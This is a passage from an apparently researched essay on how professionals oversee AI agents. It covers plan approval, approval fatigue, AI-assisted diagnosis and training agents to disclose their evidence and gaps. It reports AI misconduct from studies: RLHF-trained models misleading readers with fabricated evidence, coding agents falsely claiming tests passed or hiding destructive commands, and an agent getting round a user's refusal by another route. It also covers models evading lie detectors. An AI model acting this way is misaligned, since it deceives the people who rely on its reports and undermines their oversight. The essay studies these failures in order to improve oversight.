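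People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. They also give less attention to a question that interrupts other work, or to the fiftieth question of the day. Each step an agent builds on a wrong choice makes that choice harder to undo.

### Approving a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology and the University of Queensland, tested whether taking part in an agent's work helps people trust it appropriately. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent's original plans were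 sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated for 50% or 51% of plans in each of the four groups. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 50%.

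The results for the 63 people who could change nothing show how little their trust varied:

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (calculated) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

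The measure of calibration is doubtful for two of these tasks. The flawed credit card plan usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome, but He and colleagues counted them as miscalibrated. The trip plan was sound but almost always ended badly, and the people who trusted it were counted as calibrated. The researchers also compared trust in the finished result with the actual result, leaving out plans that participants had made worse. By that measure, trust was calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases, again with no significant difference between groups.

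Editing often made the plans worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan slightly but lowered the average quality of four others, including all three sound ones. In the alarm task, the agent got 75% and 82% of results right in the two groups that could edit, compared with 95% and 89% in the two that could not. Editors also reported more mental demand, more frustration and less confidence in the plans, but they were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

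### How a wrong plan passes review

The flawed currency plan put two transactions into one step. The software turned each step into only one action, so the agent skipped one of the transactions. A person who compared the plan with the request would have found both transactions in the plan. The tutorial had explained the rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that otherwise looked complete. One commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

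Reviewing the trip plan could not have caught the main problem, because the agent made its mistake later, when it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who approved each action had a chance to correct the mistake. Most still missed it, but they got 22% to 23% of results right, compared with 3% to 6% for those who didn't approve each action.

A plan shows whether the agent has understood the request and put the steps in a sensible order. *Waypoint* (2026) points out that it doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. The questions about a plan's assumptions discussed earlier may direct attention to those guesses. *Waypoint* also describes interviews in which experienced developers who had approved a plan sometimes assumed that the agent had followed it, and so reviewed less of the code.

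An agent can also ask the user questions before it makes edits. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan. The users answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 users changed the first plan. With this agent, users stated 14% of their requirements only after seeing its edits, compared with 41% when they used an agent without a planning stage.

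The finished workbooks were similar either way. The tasks, such as making a household budget, had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether the questions prevented errors. But people seem more willing to answer a question about one choice than to search a plan for choices they would have made differently.

### The cost of finding an error late

If an early mistake spoils every later step, waiting until delivery means repeating all of them. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the person checks after *n* steps and always notices if something is wrong. The expected number of steps to repeat after the first attempt is

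n − p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

If *p*, the chance that a step is correct, is 95% and a person checks only after step 20, the agent wastes an average of 7.8 steps, counting from its first error. Checking every five steps reduces this to 0.7 steps per check, or 2.8 in total. The three extra checks therefore save about five steps, and are worthwhile if each takes less time than 1.7 steps. The full saving is larger because the person also has fewer steps to search for the error.

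*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a more complete model of this trade-off. The model calculates where to place checks based on the time a person needs to confirm a result, find the first error and wait for the agent to redo the work. In a study, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. Checks placed by the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

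Checking every step would be excessive. One participant in an earlier interview study by Zhou and colleagues said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". The model also assumes that everything before a passed check is correct, which is risky because participants in the interview study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. An error missed at a checkpoint may be harder to find later, since people don't expect errors in work that has already passed.

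Supervising an agent by watching it is not easy either. Most users in *Plover* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary software, struggled to judge whether the agent was making progress, especially when it repeated actions with little visible effect.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve such requests by habit as they accumulate.

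Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't show whether people read them. In an experiment described in the same article, researchers replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

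The experiment didn't measure reading directly, and some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than when working with their own files. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, with a refusal rate this low, a person's approval is weak evidence that an action is safe.

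Part of the problem is that some requests don't give users enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files, so even someone who reads it carefully can't make an informed decision.

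A long record of approvals is a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Plans may need more changes, but people may also pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones.

### Before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

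In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied when physicians saw an AI's diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then entered their answers into the AI system, saw its analysis and could revise. Both groups could see a comparison that marked where the physician and the AI agreed and differed.

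Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. Some of their seven-point gain may have come from a second look at the case. After seeing the analysis, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians had few chances to overrule seriously bad advice, and the trial can't show which order makes that easier.

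The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. When the AI has seen the physician's diagnoses first, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right.

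### Swayed by wrong suggestions

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) covers harder cases, in which the AI was often wrong. The agent, PULSE, searches the medical literature and proposes a main diagnosis and three alternatives. On 82 cases of rare hormonal disease, its main diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone.

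Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then reviewed PULSE's output. They corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses but also abandoned some correct ones. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) saw PULSE's output from the start.

Huang and colleagues write that wrong suggestions swayed physicians in some cases, particularly when they came early. Their figures for final diagnoses point the other way:

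| | Own diagnosis first (5 physicians) | PULSE from the start (6 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Right main diagnosis, all 82 cases | 48% to 56% | 45% to 62% |
| Right when PULSE was wrong (35 cases, calculated) | 0 to 3 cases | 3 to 14 cases |
| Wrong when PULSE was right (47 cases, calculated) | 4 to 10 cases | 6 to 20 cases |

Physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing PULSE's output almost never reached the right final diagnosis when PULSE was wrong. Those who saw its output from the start chose a different diagnosis from PULSE's more often, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

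The results don't support the idea that diagnosing first protects doctors from bad advice. But they don't establish that early advice is safer either, because the groups were tiny and contained different people, and only one included residents. The physicians who diagnosed first also considered each case twice, and may have treated PULSE's output as the correction they were expecting.

### Recording a judgement first

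Asking professionals to record their own view before they see an agent's makes any disagreement visible. A doctor who reads the agent's diagnosis of pneumonia first may never think of heart failure, but one who has already written "heart failure" knows that one of the two diagnoses is wrong.

Answering first also has disadvantages. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients would need about an extra half hour. A lawyer who gives an agent two days of research can't do the same research first.

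Recording an answer first can also entrench a mistake, since people may defend what they have written. In the four medical experiments that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians answered first and then accepted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. The button that hid the AI's answer in the trace experiment, a weaker form of answering first, did not improve scores.

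Recording a rough view before seeing the agent's answer is most useful when the professional can form that view quickly and from evidence other than the agent's. An analyst can write down the expected size of a total in a minute, and a lawyer can note the likely answer and the leading case. The software should withhold this note from the agent until the agent has finished, so that the agent's view is independent too.

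A recorded view could also determine whether advice appears at all. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a study of 227 radiologists, whose accuracy did not improve on average with AI assistance. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar proposed leaving readings to the AI when it is confident and the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Confident clinicians would not be interrupted, but those who were wrong would miss advice that could correct them.

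### Which decisions justify an interruption

An agent should stop and ask when a mistake would be much worse to discover later. This depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how much harm it could do in the meantime. The earlier rule for when to check can be adapted to this decision. Interrupt before an action if

p × d × (H + U) > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, and d is the probability that the person would notice the error if asked. H is the irreversible harm, U is the cost of undoing the rest, and c is the cost of the interruption.

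Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and a person takes half a minute to review each request. If the person catches 17% of the wrong actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, a request is worthwhile only if a mistake would set the work back by more than about 5 hours. If they catch 5%, as the testers did after 50 requests, that rises to about 17 hours. Unnecessary requests may therefore waste time and also make people less likely to catch mistakes in the important ones.

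Anthropic rates harm on a scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Professional work has similar extremes:

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | When to involve the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Search a legal database | Nothing to undo | No interruption |
| Edit a copy of a spreadsheet | Yes, easily | At delivery |
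| Choose between "billed" and "paid" | Yes, but later steps depend on it | Before the calculation |
| Change a patient's drug order | Only until the patient takes the drug | Before the change |
| File a document with a court | Not fully, because others may already have read it | Immediately before filing |

Approving a general plan at the start isn't enough when an agent will change a dose or send a document, because the new dose or final wording may not exist yet. The request for approval should show the effect of the action, such as the old and new dose or the final document and its recipient.

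A refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a practitioner refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. If a lawyer refuses to let an agent email a draft to the other side, the agent should not upload it to a folder that the other side can open.

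## Which disclosures agents should be trained to give

How easily a professional can judge an agent's request for approval or finished work depends on the information that comes with it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already expect developers to supply some of that information.

### What the rules expect

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may enable independent review in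 other ways. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, whatever it shows the doctor.

The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and which inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and any known problems, such as missing or corrupted data. To avoid overload, it should put the information most relevant to the decision first and make more detail available. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

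Most of this information can't help a doctor judge a particular recommendation. A description of the training data is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so it fails the Bayes test, though it may still help a hospital decide whether to use the software. Only the patient-specific part can show that the software made a recommendation without a test result it needed.

The EU AI Act (2024) sets similar duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to allow effective human oversight, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to override an output. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's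 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Both sets of rules assume that people can review an output if they have access to its basis. Access is necessary, but people in the experiments described earlier often missed errors even with a full log. Neither the FDA guidance nor the two articles say how many wrong outputs reviewers should catch at a minimum. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing. A developer could therefore supply a basis for review that few doctors use.

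### Six disclosures, in order of value

The evidence favours a short disclosure with six parts. They are listed below in order of how much each is likely to help a reader tell correct work from incorrect work, relative to the time it takes to read. The order is an inference, since no experiment described here compared all six.

| Disclosure | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decisive evidence, quoted | Lay readers caught more errors with source passages than with a model's explanation | Moderate |
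| 2. Choices the agent made without instruction | Questions about assumptions led to less over-reliance than what-if questions | Weak, partly inference |
| 3. What the agent looked for and did not find | Readers often overlook missing steps | Inference |
| 4. Checks the agent ran, and those that failed or that it skipped | Coding agents' own records sometimes name the fault | Inference about readers |
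| 5. The strongest reason the answer may be wrong | Counter-arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers in two experiments | Weak to moderate |
| 6. A link to the full log | Linked displays saved time but did not measurably improve error detection | Moderate for speed, none for detection |

Quoted evidence comes first because the reader can test it without trusting the agent, although a passage can seem to support wrong advice. The agent should quote the sentence that settles the question and keep the surrounding text one click away. If it has only a passage on the same topic, it should say that no source states the point directly. In a calculation, the decisive evidence may be two counts, taken before and after a join.

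Choices the agent made without being asked rank second because a single one can change every later number without being visible in the finished work. The agent should list only the choices that could change the conclusion and give the result of choosing differently. No experiment has isolated the value of including that alternative result, but it saves the reader from having to calculate it.

Disclosing gaps ranks third, although there is almost no direct evidence about readers to support it. The argument is that a professional can often fill a gap once the agent names it, but would otherwise struggle to notice it. Admitted gaps were also a real warning in the tests of large reviews, where the agents that admitted them had missed the most defects.

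When an agent reports its checks, the details matter more than an overall verdict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests to coding agents. The agents had run tests in almost all of them. In at least 43 of the 300 (14.3%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. If the agent had included one line about that test, the user would have known where to look.

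A general statement that the tests passed is much less useful. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared coding agents' attempts at the same stage of the same task. Hidden tests of the required features passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had not. An agent should therefore report what each important check covered. Yang and colleagues describe a software plugin that started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a simulated client. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next real attempt. The researchers suggest reporting the simulated test as a success and the real start as unchecked.

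The strongest reason to doubt the agent's work comes fifth because a generic objection can make people second-guess a correct judgment. The agent should name a specific weakness or leave the line blank.

The link to the log comes last because most readers usually won't open it. Its main use is to let a reader, a colleague or a checking program verify the other five parts.

This list leaves out full reasoning traces because they are long. It also leaves out general warnings to verify, which don't help readers judge a particular output because they appear on every one, and arguments for the answer, which can hide errors when they are one-sided. A confidence figure would belong on the list if developers had shown that it was calibrated and that it separated right from wrong work of the same kind.

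### Three specimens

The patient, cases and company below are invented. A disclosure to a clinician could read:

> I recommend continuing metformin 1,000 mg twice daily. Kidney function on 14 March was "eGFR 52". The label rules out metformin below 30 and advises a review below 45. I treated the March result as current and found no later kidney test in hospital or GP records. I found no serious drug interactions, but the allergy check failed because the list did not load. My recommendation may be wrong because the patient has taken ibuprofen daily since October, which can harm the kidneys. A new test would show whether it has. The full log is attached.

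A lawyer who asked about an employment contract could receive this:

Agents should be trained to disclose their answer, the evidence for it, the choices they made, what they searched for and did not find, what they could and could not check, and why they may be wrong, and to attach the full log. For example, an agent might tell a lawyer: "The 12-month ban on working for competitors is probably enforceable. Paragraph 41 of *Alden Foods v Marsh* reads, 'Twelve months is no longer than this employer reasonably needs.' I checked this quotation against the judgment. I assumed English law because the contract names none. I searched High Court and Court of Appeal judgments up to 2 December 2026 for 'non-compete' and 'restrictive covenant' and found no later decision against *Alden*, but I could not check for pending appeals. My answer may be wrong because Marsh handled major clients and your client's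 employee did not. In *Price v Orme*, the court refused to enforce a similar ban on a junior employee. The full log is attached."

For an analyst, the earlier invoice example could produce:

> - Answer: The company billed European customers €18.6 million in 2025.
> - Evidence: 412 invoices add up to €18,604,210.
> - My choice: I counted only paid invoices, which were 412 of the 503. Counting all of them gives €23.1 million.
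> - Not found: I couldn't find credit notes because the database has no table for them.
> - Checks: No invoice number appears twice. I didn't compare the result with the company's accounts because I had no access to them.
> - Why this may be wrong: "Billed" normally includes unpaid invoices.
> - Full log: The log is attached, and the filter is in call 4.

The analyst's answer is still wrong, but the analyst no longer has to find one word in a log to discover it.

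### What software should record

Software should record events, and the model should supply judgements about them. In the specimens, software can copy the quotation from the court judgment, list the search terms and courts, count the invoices before and after the filter, and note that the allergy list did not load. The model has to identify the decisive sentence and the strongest objection.

Disclosing the choices an agent made without being asked takes both software and the model. Software can list every filter, default setting and dropped row, and the model can pick out the few that affect the answer. The model may not be able to compile the list alone, because it can acquire a habit in training without being able to report it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found this on a small scale with a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. The model's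 compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating the constraint when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

Software can also compare the model's words with the record. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used simple counts and lists of phrases to find runs in which a coding agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, or ran a destructive command and never mentioned it. In 12 runs, most of the 14 setups tested on short tasks never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut, so this kind of false report may be rare when the task is small.

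### Training for approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training rewards the main model for outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards outputs that look right to the raters, even when they contain errors the raters missed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the difference with models that are now very old. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

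| Task and what training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After the training in the first row, readers misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than tossing a coin.

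The trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked fragments of the passage that supported their answers, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs became harder to read, so readers relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled readers far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

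The same could happen to every item on the list above. If training rewards the disclosures that users approve of, an agent may learn to quote the most convincing passage instead of the decisive one, and to admit harmless assumptions.

### Training for checkable solutions

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicted whether they were correct. Each round had three steps:

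1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role at random. It earns the most for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, and with an incorrect one in the sneaky role.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material for the next round.

The ideal verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect one, however misleading. A professional likewise needs to accept an agent's work when it is correct and reject it when it is not.

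The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. With the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they had judged the untrained model's, although the trained model solved many more problems.

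The model trained in the game was less accurate, solving about 60% of the problems compared with about 80% for the one trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct, while a single model trained in a similar way to Kirchner's reached 22.3%. Part of that gap may have arisen because the single model had no space to reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

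This suggests that a separate model could write the disclosure for a professional's agent without making the agent's work worse. But Kim and Lee call a rewrite faithful if it keeps the same final answer. A rewrite could meet that standard while replacing the real reasoning with a tidier argument, so the separate model would need the software's log as well as the agent's answer.

### Rewarding honest reports separately

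OpenAI's work on *confessions* trains models with a separate reward for honesty. After a task, the model writes a second output that lists what the task required, whether the model complied, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores this confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the task, even if the model admits to cheating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the truth is usually the easiest way to earn this second reward. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more on average as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time. Admissions should be easy to confirm, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

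One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths and learned to label a sentence "(12)" whether or not it had 12 words. The judge caught fewer of these failures as training went on. But when the same judge scored the confessions, their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers later compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit failing a requirement instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where most apparent failures were borderline. Training changed little when the model had not misbehaved. The improvement may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty, although a professional would benefit from either.

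The limits of training agents to confess matter more for professional work. Models were less likely to confess accurately to failures caused by confusion than to deliberate ones. An agent that misreads "billed" as "paid", for example, doesn't know it has an error to confess. A confession may also cover only the questions developers thought to ask and miss a problem nobody foresaw. This training should therefore help most with skipped checks and known gaps, and least with the agent's misunderstandings.

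Self-reporting learned on one kind of task can carry over to very different tasks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that a model trained to admit simple factual errors also admitted hidden objectives that the researchers had given it in long agent tasks. But the same training also taught the model to make factual errors, which would be unacceptable in a professional's agent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids side effects on the work by training a separate set of weights for honest reporting, which are switched off while the main model works.

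If agents confess more often, each confession may be less informative. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) suggests that honesty training might make models confess more in general, which would narrow the difference between honest and deceptive answers.

### Rewarding disclosures that help readers decide

A true disclosure can still fail to help, so training should also reward disclosures for their effect on readers. A simple score is

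score = a + d − 1

where *a* is the share of right outputs that readers accept and *d* is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. A perfect reader scores 1. Readers who accept everything or reject everything score 0, so an agent can't earn this reward by being more persuasive or more alarming.

The results of the experiment with conservation articles show how much the choice of reward matters:

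| What readers saw | Answers accepted | Score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 71.5% | 0.65 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 0.65 |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 0.39 |

A reward for approval would favour the explanation, which had the lowest score.

The simple score treats both kinds of mistake as equally important. For a real task, developers could instead reward a disclosure for reducing the expected loss per output:

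loss = p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)(1 − a)F + t

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *M* is the time lost by missing an error, *F* is the time lost by rejecting correct work, and *t* is the reading time. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and rejecting correct work wastes an hour. If missing an error wastes 20 hours, the loss, excluding reading time, is about 32 minutes with the passages and 72 with the explanation. If missing an error wastes only one hour, the loss is smaller with the explanation, at about 5 minutes compared with 10 for the passages. Developers would have to set *M* and *F* for each kind of work, with advice from the people who do it.

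Training could proceed as follows:

1. Agents complete tasks with known answers, and developers keep both the right and the wrong results.
2. With each result fixed, the agent writes several disclosures for it.
3. Readers see the result with one disclosure and accept or reject it.
4. Software compares the disclosure with the log. A disclosure with a false statement earns nothing. The others earn a reward if readers made the right decision.

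An agent's result has to stay fixed while it learns what to disclose, because it might otherwise learn to make obvious mistakes that readers can easily reject. Its disclosures also have to be checked against the log, because a false disclosure can still lead a reader to the right decision. For example, an invented quotation can persuade a lawyer to accept a correct answer.

Yang and colleagues propose a useful test for such a reward. Evaluators would compare three reports of the same work, one that overstates it, one that is faithful and one that hedges too much. All three should receive the same score for the task but different scores for reporting. The hedged report matters because penalizing only false claims encourages agents to claim nothing. One agent in their study reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. A good correction would name the missed place and still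 report the other six.

### Objections to this reward

An agent could learn to exploit its readers' habits. The programs that passed readers' own tests in Wen's experiment show how. A model can exploit an AI judge too. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict the responses of software tools and learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

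Training against a lie detector seems to produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied this with a detector that flagged lies during training. According to a summary of that work, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), deception fell when the detector caught most lies, the model learned from responses it had not generated itself during training, and a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Developers can also retrain the readers on deceptive disclosures, as in prover-verifier games, and test the result with human reviewers who were kept out of training. None of this guarantees honesty, which is another reason to let software record the facts.

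Testing disclosures on professional readers is expensive. To detect an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of errors that readers reject, with the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 390 wrong outputs for each type of disclosure. If half of the outputs are wrong and each takes five minutes to judge, that is 65 hours of work per type. A company could afford this to test a finished agent, but not for the many thousands of judgements that training requires. Smaller models would have to make those judgements during training, with professionals checking at intervals that the improvements also help human readers. Poor reports also create extra work for users. Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a false claim, resolving it took 4.3 further user messages on average.

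The stand-in readers may fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise lies told by other models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely did better than models that had only been given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat them. The success with school mathematics also may not extend to contracts or diagnoses, where the right answer is often disputed. Developers should therefore train on many kinds of work and test on professions left out of the training. They should also prefer disclosures that ordinary software can check, such as row counts, which mean the same thing in every field.

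Readers also differ in what they can check. A dermatologist may see at once that a passage doesn't settle the question, while a general practitioner may need the missing fact stated. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar problem when a model did the checking. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable with a ten-thousandth. Training also failed with a verifier as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

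Developers could train agents with readers who have different levels of expertise and score each group separately, so that gains for specialists don't hide losses for everyone else. The wording and amount of background could vary with the reader, but the facts, gaps and objections should stay the same. If a group still can't tell right work from wrong with the best disclosure, the work should go to someone who can.
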